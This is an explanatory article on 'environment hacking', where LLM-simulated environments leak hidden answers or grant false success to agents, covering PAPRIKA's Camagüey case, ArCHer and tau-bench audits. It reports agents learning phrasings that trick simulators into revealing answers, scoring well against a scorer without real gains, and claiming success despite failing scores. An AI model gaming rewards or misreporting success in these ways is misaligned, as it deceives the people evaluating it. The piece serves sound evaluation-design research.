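# Environment hacking in LLM-simulated task environments: leaked answers, false success and what LLM judges catch

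## How a language model can play the environment, and how its success signal goes wrong

Environment hacking is a fault in tests and training tasks where one language model acts and a second simulates its environment. The second model reveals information it should have withheld, or declares a task solved when it is not, and the first model benefits from the error. The term comes from *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the PAPRIKA training method.

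An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps. It needs an environment to interact with, such as a customer with a broken phone or a patient with a cough. Researchers can write this environment as a program or have people play it, but many now use another language model, and they often let that model also decide whether the agent has succeeded.

### A game with a secret word

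In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of a thing and the other gets twenty yes-or-no questions to find out what it is. In the machine version, the guesser is the agent, the model being tested or trained. The other player is the simulator, the model that plays the environment. The designer writes the hidden answer, say "gloves", into the simulator's instructions, which the agent never sees. The instructions also include the rules: answer truthfully, reply only yes or no, and do not give the word away.

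Many designs also rely on the simulator to decide when the game ends. In the prompt that *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) uses, one model is given the secret, replies "Yes" or "No" to questions about its properties, and replies "Correct" when the questioner names it. A city-guessing game in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) is similar. The model with the city in its prompt must answer truthfully, never reveal the name, detect when the other player has said it, and end the game. The success signal is whatever marks an attempt as solved. In the gloves game, it is the phrase "Goal reached". The software running the game records a win when it finds that phrase, and in training the agent's reward can depend on it.

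An attempt's trajectory is the full record of every message and action on both sides. A designer who distrusts the simulator's verdict can add a judge, a separate model call that reads the attempt, or perhaps only its last question, and decides whether the agent earned the win. In an audit, people or a model review finished trajectories and count the errors.

To prevent leakage, *GuessingGame* (2025) uses separate instances for the guesser, the model that holds the secret, and a checker that screens the questions. This keeps the secret out of the guesser's own context, but it doesn't stop the model that holds the secret from revealing it in a reply. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), every reply has an answer field and a status field. The status stays at "continue" until the agent has identified the exact target, so a "yes" to "Is it something you wear?"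 doesn't count as a win.

### Why a model plays the part

A language model can usually use general knowledge to answer a player's question about gloves, such as "Could you lose one and still have the other?" A conventional program could answer it only if somebody had stored the answer in advance, along with answers to every other question a player might think of, in every wording.

Programs work well when the designer can list the questions beforehand. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both programs and language models. In its logic, arithmetic and gene-regulation problems, the agent picks a variable from a fixed list and an algorithm returns its value. In its version of twenty questions, the agent writes its own questions and a language model answers "yes", "no" or, if there is no clear answer, "pass". *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) simplifies the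 game so that logical rules can check the answers. The tested model holds a word from a fixed set, and the questions concern only the dictionary categories the word belongs to, so the rules can catch an answer that contradicts earlier ones. This restriction excludes other questions, such as one about losing one of the pair.

Researchers also use simulators to save time and money. *LMRL Gym* (2023), an early collection of such tasks that includes a city-guessing game, gave up some realism for simulators because researchers must run a trained agent many times, and real conversations with people are too slow for that. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnvSimBench* that hand-built software is expensive to make, hard to extend and limited in the situations it covers. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) did without the real system. A model given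 descriptions of the tools, a reference trajectory and the format of the replies produced realistic feedback without access to the actual test data.

Realistic feedback can still be wrong. Liu and colleagues describe simulators that report changes that never happened, contradict themselves within a reply, and lose track of earlier changes. Losing track matters less in twenty questions, where the secret doesn't change, than in a simulated shop, where a refund from ten messages ago should still be in the accounts.

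The simulator also needs enough information to be convincing, but it can give away anything it is told. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) treats this trade-off as a central difficulty of simulating users. The agent's task there is to infer a user's preferences, so the simulated user, a simulator that plays only the person the agent talks to, is not shown them. *MultiVerse* (2026) cannot withhold the hidden details from its simulator, because its agents have to obtain them from the user. One such detail is the time of a family dinner. Its simulator gets a short list of hidden items, answers direct questions from the list and declines questions outside it. Neither approach works for the gloves game, because the simulator needs the word to answer questions about it.

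### Leaks, false successes and false failures

A leak is a simulator reply that gives the agent hidden information the simulator's rules require it to withhold. Suppose the hidden word is "gloves" and the agent asks whether people wear the thing on their feet. The simulator replies, "No, gloves go on the hands." The agent then asks, "Is it gloves?" and the simulator replies, "Goal reached." The agent named the right word and the simulator correctly confirmed it, so a judge that reads only the final question will count this as a success. It will miss the leak in the previous turn.

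The attempt is a false success, meaning that it counts as solved although the agent did not solve the task under its rules. A false success can also occur without a leak. For example, the agent might ask, "Is it something you wear on your hands in winter?" and the simulator might mistake the description for a guess and reply, "Goal reached." No one has said "gloves", and the agent might have guessed "mittens" next. A judge needs only the secret word and that one question to overturn this verdict, but it has to read the whole trajectory to catch the leak in the first attempt.

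Leaks do not always decide the outcome. The agent can overlook one, or it may already have narrowed the possibilities to gloves and mittens. Whether a win after such a late leak counts as false depends on how strict the rules are. It would count as false under the ordinary rules of twenty questions, where the guesser should get only yes-or-no answers.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) reports an example from simulated telephone support. The simulated customer was instructed to give information only when the agent asked for it, but one customer opened the conversation with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." This removed a step the task was meant to test, yet the attempt still earned full reward. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's success rate only as a secondary guide to a simulator's quality, because a simulator that reveals constraints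 too early or makes up details can lead the agent to success while breaking its own instructions.

An error by the simulator or the grader can also cause a false failure, in which an attempt counts as failed though the agent was not at fault. Suppose the answer in a guessing game is "gloves". The agent asks whether the things come in pairs, the simulator wrongly answers no, and the agent uses its remaining questions on things like hats. Or the agent guesses "a glove" and the simulator rejects it because it isn't plural. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, screens its simulated callers for similar faults. Some callers give the crucial information and hang up in the same turn, so the agent can't act on it, and others never give the information.

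Environment hacking covers only the errors that benefit the agent. These are wrong observations during the task, including leaks, and a false success signal at the end. The term excludes false failures, but any count of errors should still include them because they also distort the success rate. When a simulator makes both kinds of mistake, they can offset each other and produce a believable success rate even though many verdicts are wrong.

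### Slip or manipulation

An error the simulator makes unprompted is a slip, and one caused by the agent's messages is manipulation. John Smith's phone number looks like a slip, because the simulator revealed it before the agent had asked for it.

The clearest early case of manipulation is in *ArCHer* (2024), which trained a small GPT-2 model on a city-guessing game. The agent lost a point for every question until it named the city, so training reinforced phrasings that tricked the simulator into revealing the name, and the agent easily learned to use them. *ArCHer* fixed this with a few lines of code that replaced any simulator reply containing the city's name with "I cannot answer that question."

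*ArCHer* is persuasive because it describes a training run in which a behavior appeared and earned reward. A single trajectory is much harder to interpret. Suppose the agent writes, "This is my last question. Is it a scarf? Let me know what it was if I'm wrong," and the simulator replies, "No, it was gloves." The request may have caused the leak, or the simulator might have revealed the answer anyway, since people who play guessing games normally tell the loser the answer.

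Let *p* be the chance that the simulator reveals the word after the message as written, and *q* the chance after the same question without the request. The request's contribution is *p* − *q*. If *p* is 0.30 and *q* is 0.28, the simulator reveals the word almost as often without the request. If *q* is instead 0.01, the request accounts for nearly all of the chance of a reveal. One transcript shows a single outcome with the request and none without it, so estimating the difference requires returning to that point in the game and running both versions many times.

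Other evidence can stand in for such reruns. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call user-simulator hacking, in which an agent learns phrasings that draw extra hints or favorable responses from one particular simulator. They tracked agents through training and tested them with a different model playing the user. If an agent's scores stay high with the simulator it trained with but fall with the new one, it has probably learned the first simulator's habits along with the task.

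In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write strategies under simulated regulations, and a second model scored the results. A high score could mean that a strategy had found a real loophole in the regulations or that it happened to suit the scoring model. In paired comparisons, the trained model could not reliably predict which of two strategies would score higher, and the researchers took this as evidence that its strategies exploited the regulations rather than the scorer. The test is indirect, because training can favor wording that the scorer rates highly even if the trained model cannot identify that wording when asked.

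None of this requires intent. "Hacking" is used here as in "reward hacking", the established term for a model getting high scores without doing what the designers wanted. The agent in *ArCHer* did not need to plan to deceive anyone, because the reward alone made some phrasings more frequent than others. "Hacking" also covers cases where the environment slips and the agent benefits without having done anything to cause it.

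### How a coded checker differs

Agents exploit flaws in ordinary software too, but there the flaw stays in place and anyone can find it again. In *CausalGame* (2026), a set of coded games that test causal reasoning, one agent worked out the hidden scenario from the name of a data field, without using any data it had collected. The flaw was in the interface, and the fix was to mask the identifier and block the agent's access to the administrative and configuration endpoints. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately gives a model write access to the program that scores it, to create a clean and reproducible setting for studying reward hacking.

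When a language model simulates an environment, its errors can't be traced to a faulty line of code. The designer can add a sentence to the prompt, but this changes the odds of an error without ruling it out. The same question can get a different reply on the next run, and even with randomness switched off, a small change in wording may change the reply. Liu and colleagues' *EnvSimBench* compares a simulator's predictions with the output of executable code, which makes errors visible and repeatable. This works only where such code exists, and designers often use a language model because they have no such code.

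The two kinds of checker also respond differently when an agent claims success. *CausalGame* recorded 39 sessions in which the agent's closing remarks claimed success although its submitted design scored clearly below the winning threshold, in some cases near 50% against a required 75%. These claims did not change the program's score. When a language model referees the game, such a claim becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its verdict. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often agree with an agent's mistakes, and that training can then teach the agent to win the simulator's approval instead of doing the task.

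Some tests combine the two. In the τ-bench family of customer-service tests, which Zeng and colleagues present as an example to follow, a language model plays the customer, but code compares the final state of a database with the correct one. This check cannot count a description as a guess, but it also cannot detect what happened with John Smith, because the database ends up the same whether the agent asked for the phone number or received it unasked.

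## Guessing games and role-play in PAPRIKA: a leaked city and an audit of 200 successes

PAPRIKA is a method for teaching a small language model to gather information by asking good questions. Tajwar and colleagues had the model attempt thousands of short tasks, usually twenty times each, and then trained it on its own successes, with the shortest success on each task as the preferred example. The agent can therefore learn to copy a false success. The agent was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. When a task needed a simulator, they usually used GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. Both models date from 2024, and Tajwar and colleagues first posted the paper in February 2025.

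### Six tasks in code, four played by a model

PAPRIKA has ten groups of tasks. Ordinary programs run six of them: Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind, Battleship, Minesweeper, a puzzle in which rows of cells change by a hidden rule, and a game of chance in which the agent tries several buttons and then names the one that gives the highest reward. A language model simulates the environment in the other four, because responding to the agent in those tasks requires general knowledge.

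In Wordle, the agent has six tries at a secret five-letter word, and after each try it learns which letters are in the right place, which belong elsewhere in the word and which do not occur. Either a language model or code could have given this feedback, but Tajwar and colleagues found that models like GPT-4o-mini could not apply the simple rules accurately, so they used code. The models probably struggled because they take in text as chunks of several letters, which makes it awkward to compare two words letter by letter. Accuracy also matters more here than in a looser game. If the simulator reports that a word has no *t* when it has two, the agent will rule out the right answer and may never come back to it.

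The code also departs from the usual Wordle rule. In the paper's sample of Wordle feedback, the secret word is "toast" and the guess is "boost". The program reports that the first *o* is in the right place and that the second exists in the word "but in a different position". "Toast" has only one *o*, which the first has already matched, so the usual rule would mark the second as absent. In a game printed later in the paper, the trained agent makes the same guess, concludes that there is another *o* to place, and tries to place it, but still guesses "toast" on its fifth try. This error works against the agent, and anyone can reproduce it by entering the same two words.

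The four simulated groups differ in how freely the simulator may talk and in what its success signal means:

| Task group | Training tasks | Test tasks | Simulator's replies | When the simulator should say "Goal reached" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | 1,499 | 367 | "Yes", "no" or "Goal reached" | The agent has named the exact topic |
| Guess my city | 500 | 185 | Free text that never names the city or country | The agent has named the city |
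| Customer service | 628 | 200 | Free text that never gives the solution | The agent has found or solved the problem |
| Murder mystery | 203 | 50 | Free text in which no character confesses | The agent has made any final accusation |

The agent has up to twenty turns in each of them. A second GPT-4o-mini call, in a separate conversation, acts as the judge at every turn. Its prompt contains the true answer and the agent's latest message, and it returns either "valid" or "not valid". Tajwar and colleagues ran both the simulator and the judge at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word, to keep the environment as similar as possible for different agents.

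### Twenty questions and its three permitted replies

In twenty questions, the agent starts with a category, such as "a clothing", and has to find the exact topic. The code accepts only three replies from the simulator. If the simulator gives any other reply, the code calls it again, and after five such replies it discards the attempt. At temperature 0, a repeated call will often return the same text, so the retries probably prevent few discards.

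This check stops the most obvious kind of leak. A reply like "No, gloves go on the hands" never reaches the agent, because it isn't on the list. But the check tests only the form of a reply, so a wrong "no" still gets through, as does a "Goal reached" when the agent hasn't reached the goal. Tajwar and colleagues noticed the second error in their simulator and added the judge to filter it out.

Both prompts try to define what counts as naming the topic. In the simulator's prompt, if the topic is software engineering, a guess of "engineer" should get a no, but a question about whether the occupation is a type of engineering should get a yes. In the judge's examples, asking whether the invention has wheels does not win when the topic is "car", nor does asking whether the company makes iPhones when the topic is Apple.

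Even with these examples, a judge told to check for a precise guess of "Gloves" could reject the agent's guess of "a glove" in the sample prompt.

A harder case is a game that Tajwar and colleagues chose for the project's website as an example of good questioning. The topic was "prime numbers", in the category of concepts. The trained agent established that the concept was mathematical, then a number, then a whole number, and remarked along the way that it was getting close to a specific number. Its eighth question was whether the concept was a prime number, and the simulator replied "Goal reached". The untrained model had failed on this topic in all four attempts.

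The agent's remark suggests that it was looking for one particular number, such as seven, and asking about a property of that number. If so, the simulator mistook a property question for a guess, and the overlap in wording hid the mistake. The simulator had also contributed to the confusion by confirming that the concept was a number, which is doubtful because the topic covers infinitely many numbers. A more generous reading is that the agent said the right words and its intent doesn't matter under the rules. A judge that reads only the final question can hardly choose between the two readings, since the clue is in an earlier message.

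*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) trains small models on a twenty-questions game and then tests them on several PAPRIKA tasks. Under its rules, any question that mentions the secret word ends the game in a win. The trained agent learned to exploit this by naming a category together with a few of its members, for instance asking about vegetables "such as, carrot, onion or potato". One such question tests the category and three guesses at once. A win of this kind is legitimate there, but PAPRIKA's judge, which requires a precise guess, might well reject it.

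### Cities and broken refrigerators

In Guess my city, the agent can ask open questions, such as what the city is best known for. The simulator is told to be as informative as it can within the rules but never to name the city or its country, although it may confirm a name the agent proposes. These instructions can conflict, because the most useful clue about a city often comes close to revealing its name.

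Tajwar and colleagues consider strict string matching impossible for the open-ended tasks, and a fixed list of permitted replies would indeed ruin them. A narrower check would be possible for cities, such as *ArCHer*'s filter, which blocked any reply containing the city's name and needs no list of permitted replies. Such a filter has to ignore accents, or it will miss "Camaguey" when looking for "Camagüey". Nothing comparable exists for a customer's broken appliance, where the hidden answer is a whole sentence that the simulator can give away in many wordings.

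The judge in the city game checks that the agent has not asked outright for the name of the city or country, and that its message contains the right name, allowing for variant spellings. The judge sees only the latest message, so when the agent guesses correctly, it can't detect an outright request made in an earlier turn. It would have processed that request at the time, but it gives forbidden requests the same "not valid" verdict as ordinary questions, so the record of verdicts wouldn't reveal the request either.

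In customer service, the simulator plays someone with little technical knowledge, but its prompt contains the solution. In the printed example, the refrigerator beeps and doesn't cool properly because its door is slightly open. The sample message for the judge comes from an agent that asks about the temperature settings and then whether the doors are closed properly. According to the prompts, if a car won't start for lack of fuel, a suggestion to check the fuel level should count as a fix. By that standard, asking whether the refrigerator doors are closed also counts.

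An agent could meet this standard by listing every cause it can think of in one message, since PAPRIKA's prompt encourages speed and doesn't limit the number of suggestions. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* reuses the task but prevents this by allowing the agent only one question at a time, which an automated check enforces. For guess my city, it uses three such checks: the final guess must contain the city's name, a turn may contain only one question, and the agent may propose only one city at a time. These checks constrain the agent but don't test whether the simulator behaved correctly.

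That omission matters because newer simulators also make mistakes in these tasks. In one session from the 2026 work, an agent asks about one car model after another to identify the customer's car. The simulated customer says it is a Toyota Camry, a few questions later a Honda Accord, then a Camry again, then an Accord again. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a far larger model than the agents being tested, played the customer. The contradiction didn't help the agent, since the make of the car was irrelevant, but it was a wrong observation that could not be found by inspecting the agent's messages.

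### Murder mystery, where the judge decides alone

In the murder mystery, the usual success signal, "Goal reached", means only that the game is over. The agent plays a detective, and the simulator describes rooms, objects and evidence and speaks for the suspects and witnesses. Under its prompt, the simulator should answer a final accusation with "Goal reached" and nothing else, whoever the detective has accused. The judge alone decides whether the agent named the right person.

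In the printed scenario, a curator has been killed at a museum in Tokyo. The agent plays the detective, and its briefing lists three suspects and mentions the murderer, a janitor named Akiko, as a witness. The judge's prompt contains the whole story, including the fingerprints and the forged documents, and the detective's last message. The detective has to announce an accusation, and confronting a character is not enough.

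One lenient verdict from the judge is enough to produce a false success in this task, because the simulator is expected to say "Goal reached" even after a wrong accusation. In twenty questions, a false success also requires the simulator to say "Goal reached" when the agent hasn't earned it. A detective can also succeed by luck, since the briefing has four names and a random accusation is right one time in four. The rules count that as a true success, though it doesn't show much detective work.

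*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* rewrites the prompt so that the simulator outputs "Goal reached" only after a clear, direct accusation of the true culprit, and the game continues after a wrong one. The same model now simulates the world and judges the outcome, with no additional check. The paper justifies this by arguing that the task is complex enough to need long, many-sided inquiries. Under the new rule, a detective could accuse one person after another until one accusation is correct, although none of the printed games shows an agent doing this.

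One of those games does show how unclear the verdict can be. A landlord in Bangladesh has died of poison, and the murderer is the housekeeper, Panna. The agent, a model that has not yet had its reinforcement learning, is stuck repeating that the housekeeper had access to the study and is the most likely murderer. The simulator copies this message back almost word for word, including the part about the likely murderer, and then continues the scene. The agent repeats much the same text, now saying that the housekeeper is most likely to have poisoned the landlord, and receives "Goal reached".

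The two messages are nearly the same, but only the second closed the case. Neither makes the direct accusation that the prompt requires. Before the second message, the simulator had already named the likely murderer, and earlier it had produced a journal entry linking Panna to the boats. A judge applying PAPRIKA's rule about announced accusations might have rejected this win.

### The Camagüey transcript

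Tajwar and colleagues show one case of environment hacking in detail, from the game guess my city. The hidden answer was Camagüey, in Cuba. The agent had gathered clues about Spanish colonial influence, carnival, sugar and rum, and it guessed Santiago de Cuba. It asked the simulator whether this was correct and called the guess its "12th and final question", although the rules allowed twenty.

The simulator replied that the guess was wrong and named Camagüey as the correct city. Its prompt prohibits revealing the city "UNDER ANY CIRCUMSTANCES" and describes how to respond to a player who asks for the name. The agent then wrote a long farewell in which it conceded that it "didn't quite get it", called Camagüey a beautiful city, and went through the clues that should have led it there. According to Tajwar and colleagues, the judge failed to catch any of this.

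The printed part of the game contains no "Goal reached". The success may have come from the judge's own verdict on the farewell, which names the right city, or from something later in the conversation.

Tajwar and colleagues don't explain why the judge missed the leak, but the printed prompt suggests a likely reason. It gives the judge the true city and the agent's latest message, but not the simulator's previous reply, where the leak occurred. The agent's farewell contains the right name and no request for it, so it meets both of the judge's conditions.

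The missing context only partly explains why the judge accepted the farewell. Even on its own, the message reads as if the player has lost, since a winner would have no reason to write that it should have guessed the city earlier. A careful person would have questioned that line. But the judge's instructions are about the city's name and how the agent asks about it, so a model that applies them literally has no grounds to reject the message. If the agent had answered the leak with just "Is it Camagüey?", the message would not have contained even that clue.

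The three automated checks from the 2026 work would not have helped, because the farewell names the city, contains no questions and gives only one candidate.

The agent is also hard to blame. Tajwar and colleagues write that the simulator gave the answer away "after being asked about it", but the excerpt shows the agent asking only whether its guess was right, which the rules permit. Its announcement of a final question may have contributed by making the game seem finished. At temperature 0, a few replays of the turn without the announcement would be enough to test that. Based on the excerpt, a slip by the simulator is the simpler explanation.

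### Three errors in 200 successes

To find out how common such cases were, Tajwar and colleagues manually examined 200 successful attempts drawn at random from across the four simulated tasks. Three of them (1.5%) showed environment hacking. All 200 had already passed the judge, so 1.5% is an estimate of the hacking rate after filtering.

Three cases are few to base a rate on. The simplest textbook interval, 1.5% plus or minus 1.7 percentage points, reaches below zero, which makes no sense for a rate. The Wilson interval is better suited to rare events. For an observed share *p* in a sample of size *n*, its two ends are

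(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.015 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 4.3%. The audit is thus compatible with one false success in 200 and also with one in 23. The interval allows only for the luck of the draw. It assumes that the readers recognized every case in front of them, and a question like the one about prime numbers shows that this depends on what they were prepared to count.

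The audit gives no breakdown by task, although the four tasks have very different safeguards. After filtering, the first-stage training data contained 6,257 successes in twenty questions, 2,576 in guess my city, 1,467 in customer service and 435 in murder mystery. If the 200 audited attempts had the same proportions, about 117 were games of twenty questions, where the simulator can't leak a name, and only about eight were murder mysteries. Even if none of those eight contained an error, the true error rate for murder mystery could be as high as 32%. If all three errors were among the roughly 48 city games, the error rate there would be about 6%, four times the overall rate.

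The paper also doesn't report the rate of false successes before the judge was applied. Tajwar and colleagues say that the judge "seems to reduce" their number, which is plausible, but the three that remained could have been three of four or three of forty. To find out, we would need to know how many claimed wins the judge rejected, then reread them to see how many rejections were right.

A sample of successes also leaves out false failures, where a correct answer is marked wrong. Tajwar and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini, their simulator, often treated Kiev and Kyiv as two different cities, so an agent could name the right city under its other spelling and be told it was wrong. If the judge only filters claimed wins, as they describe, it can't reverse that verdict.

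The judge's prompt states that Kiev and Kyiv are the same city, presumably because somebody had run into the problem, but this covers only one pair of names. Since GPT-4o-mini plays both roles, any other gap in its geography is likely to affect both. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, which tested the PAPRIKA-trained model in its own city game, also gave one model two roles. Qwen3-8B both answered the questions and ruled out cities based on the answers. The paper argues that this should be harmless because the questions are factual, which leaves little room for a model to favor its own opinions. This argument addresses favoritism but not factual mistakes, which two copies of a model can share.

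Another possible false failure appears in a game about an orca. The untrained agent asks whether the animal has gills, and the printed reply is "yes", although orcas have lungs. The agent's next message says that the animal has no gills, so either it misread the wrong answer as the right one or the table contains a misprint. The agent failed at this topic in all four attempts. If the reply really was "yes", this is the sort of error that an audit of failures would have caught.

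### GPT-4o and the simulators that came after it

Tajwar and colleagues write that GPT-4o-mini frequently confused Kiev with Kyiv or gave away the answer, and that they had never seen GPT-4o, a stronger simulator, do either. They used the smaller model because it cost less. The project spent about $20,000 on calls to such models, although running every experiment once would have cost no more than $1,000.

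The observation is believable, but the paper doesn't give the number of GPT-4o games behind it, and the strength of the evidence depends on that number. If GPT-4o had the same 1.5% error rate as the audited successes, someone who read 100 of its successes would still have a 22% chance of finding no error. With 200, the chance would fall to about 5%, and only then would finding no errors start to look like real evidence of improvement.

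"Frequently" is also somewhat at odds with the 1.5% figure. If GPT-4o-mini often gave away the answer and the judge couldn't see the leaks, one would expect more than three cases in 200. The large share of twenty-questions games in the data may partly explain the gap. Other leaks may have come in games the agent lost, or on the last turn, too late for the agent to use them. "Frequently" may also mean only that leaks were more common than with GPT-4o. Counting leaks in all attempts, successful or not, would settle this.

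All these figures describe models from 2024, but much newer simulators have since been tested on twenty questions. Huang and colleagues had a person label 300 questions without seeing the models' answers. GPT-5-mini matched the labels on 94% to 95% of them and GPT-5.4 on 96%. Most disagreements involved blurred categories. Asked whether a T-Rex is a living thing, GPT-5-mini said no, presumably because the species is extinct, while GPT-5.4 and the annotator said yes.

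They then looked for errors that could have affected a game's result. They took 1,669 turns on which two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed on a definite yes or no. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer on 99.9% of these turns, and 110 of the 111 games had no identifiable error. The guessing agent lost 72% of the games, so simulator errors can't explain its record. The 99.9% figure slightly overstates the simulator's accuracy, because it excludes questions on which the two reference models disagreed, where a simulator is most likely to make mistakes. Still, ordinary wrong answers now look like a minor problem in this game.

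However, the study measures whether answers are correct, and the simulator in the Camagüey game was correct that the city was Camagüey and not Santiago de Cuba. Its mistake was revealing the answer. A simulator restricted to "yes", "no" and "pass" has little opportunity to make that mistake, so its accuracy in twenty questions is weak evidence of how well the same model would avoid revealing an answer in free conversation.

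*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) uses GPT-4o as both the simulated user and the judge, and after every turn the agent submits its best guess outside the conversation, where only the judge sees it. The simulated user therefore never sees a wrong guess that it might correct. With this setup, the simulator in the Camagüey game would not have seen the guess "Santiago de Cuba" or an announcement of a final question that it could treat as the end of the game. The simulator could still reveal the answer in reply to an ordinary question, and the agent could then copy it into its next guess.

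## Simulated customers in τ-bench and its successors: errors that help and errors that hinder

In PAPRIKA's customer-service game, the simulated customer could end an attempt by announcing a win. τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, judges success mainly by the database check, so the customer can affect the result only through what it says or does during the conversation.

### A script for the customer and a check on the database

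*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong et al., 2025) kept the retail and airline tasks of the original τ-bench and added a telecom domain. Each task comes with instructions, seen only by the simulated customer, that give the reason for the call, what the customer knows, and how to react to various answers. In one retail task, Ivan Hernandez asks when his order will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants to cancel the air purifier in it. If that is impossible, he wants to cancel the whole order, but only if the refund can go to a gift card. General guidelines also require every customer to follow the script, invent nothing, and wait for the agent to ask before giving information.

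The agent works from a different document, the company's policy, and has tools for looking up and changing records. The script and the policy together determine what the database should look like at the end. Some tasks add other criteria, such as whether the agent told the customer a particular fact, or whether a statement about the conversation is true according to a language model. A language model can therefore still help determine success, but as a separate judge and not as the customer.

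In telecom, the customer also operates a phone, a small program with 15 functions that read its state and 15 that change it. Only the customer can use these functions. In the sample task, the customer is John Smith, the caller who volunteered his number in the *UserProxyBench* example. His phone has no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent has to work this out from his answers and talk him through both repairs. Afterwards the program checks only that the phone is connected.

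### How a customer can hand the agent a success

The telecom check would credit the agent even if John Smith turned off airplane mode and reseated the SIM card on his own initiative, because the phone would then have service. The guidelines try to prevent this by allowing the customer to use the phone only when the agent asks.

A customer can also reveal a step that the agent should have found. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a banking domain in which the agent has to search about 700 documents for the rules. One customer, Yuki Nakamura, wants to close a credit card because of its annual fee. Bank policy requires the agent to rule out several obstacles, ask for her reason and record it, and then, because she has been a customer for three years, offer to waive the fee for a year. Her script has her accept the offer if the agent makes it, and adds: "do NOT ask for this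 yourself as you are not aware it exists."

Like the simulator with the word "gloves" in its prompt, the one playing Yuki could leak the answer. If it asked, "Couldn't you just waive the fee?", the agent would learn the key step without finding the document. A leak would help less here than in a guessing game, because to get the database right the agent would still have to pay off a $75 balance, log the reason for closing the card, and set the waiver to end on the correct date.

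Shi and colleagues write that many simulated users act as "unwitting oracles" by revealing later states of a conversation to the agent. Their own simulated customers follow rules that depend on what has happened so far. For example, a customer who has lost three debit cards mentions finding one in a jacket pocket only after the agent has frozen all three. These rules specify when the customer should speak, but Yuki's script still contains the waiver from the start, so the simulator has to withhold information it already has.

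A simulated customer can also help the agent by saying too little. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) adapts τ²-bench to five languages used in Southeast Asia. Its translation worksheet includes an airline task about a cancellation the rules don't allow, which the agent must refuse even after the customer argues that she was told she didn't need insurance. If the simulated customer accepts the first refusal and never makes that argument, the agent leaves the booking alone, the database is correct, and the attempt counts as a success. The agent did nothing wrong, but it never faced the pressure the task was meant to apply.

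To tell any of these attempts from an earned success, somebody has to read the conversation and compare it with the customer's script.

### What the τ²-bench audit counted

Barres and colleagues had two human annotators review each conversation, with access to the customer's script, the guidelines and the full record of messages and tool calls. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, played both the agent and the customer. The annotators looked for customer turns that broke the guidelines, departed from the script, misused the phone or didn't fit the conversation.

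In the airline domain, they found errors at a rate of 47 per 100 conversations and critical errors at a rate of 13 per 100. The rates were 40 and 12 in retail, and 16 and 6 in telecom. These figures count errors, so the share of conversations affected could be slightly lower if any conversation had more than one.

The table lists three critical errors in 50 telecom conversations, and the running text also gives 6%. An appendix prints one of the three, in which the customer agrees to a transfer to a human and hangs up before the agent can make it. The table caption's claim that the domain had no critical errors is evidently a mistake.

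Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom error rates to the phone, which gives the simulated customer real readings to report and limits what it can do. The drop in the overall error rate, from 40% in retail to 16% in telecom, is large enough to take seriously, but the halving of critical errors is much less certain. Critical errors occurred in three of 50 telecom conversations, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 2% to 16%. They occurred in six retail conversations, and the percentages imply that there were also 50 of these, which gives an interval of 6% to 24%.

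The types of error support the explanation better than the critical rates do. In all eight telecom errors, the customer hung up too early during a transfer. None involved an invented phone reading or a customer who made repairs unasked. In airline, the customer invented or misstated details in 15 of the 47 errors and left out a required demand in 11. Most of the rest were breaches of the conversation format, which usually did no harm. Although no unprompted repairs appeared in 50 conversations, their true rate could still be up to about 7%.

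The definition of "critical" matters more than any of these percentages. Barres and colleagues call an error "critical" if it prevents the agent from completing the task, and "benign" otherwise. A customer who gives away the solution doesn't stop the agent, so if the annotators marked such a leak at all, they counted it as benign, along with harmless formatting slips. The appendix sorts the errors into four types (format breaches, ending the conversation too early, ungrounded details and missing demands), and none of them covers a customer who reveals too much.

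The 13%, 12% and 6% are therefore estimates of how often the customer put the agent at risk of a false failure, and they don't measure false successes. The PAPRIKA audit covered only successes, so it could not find false failures.

GPT-4.1 failed about 26% of retail attempts. If the simulated customer made an error that ruled out success in 12% of attempts, those errors could account for nearly half of the failures. That is an upper limit, because the agent might have failed some of those attempts anyway.

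Shi and colleagues repeated the audit for their banking tasks, with a newer model, GPT-5.2, playing the customer. They drew two conversations for each of 97 tasks, and two annotators with customer service experience labeled every customer message. Only 4 of the 194 conversations (2.1%) had a critical error. The stated purpose was to verify that customer errors "do not unfairly penalize or reward agents". But the definition of a critical error again covers only behavior that can stop a correct agent from succeeding, so the audit did not test for errors that unfairly reward agents.

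After the main experiments, they also reviewed all trajectories for shortcuts and loopholes that let an agent succeed without reasoning over the intended documents. This check does target undeserved success, but it was looking for flaws in the design of the tasks, and a simulated customer leaking information in one conversation isn't a design flaw.

### Labels for both directions

*SEATauBench* uses a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to review each conversation and give every customer error one of three labels. "Critical_helped" means the error "helped the agent succeed inappropriately", for instance because the customer supplied information it should have withheld. "Critical_hindered" means the error made the task harder or impossible, as when the customer gives incorrect information or contradicts its script. "Minor" means the error didn't influence the outcome.

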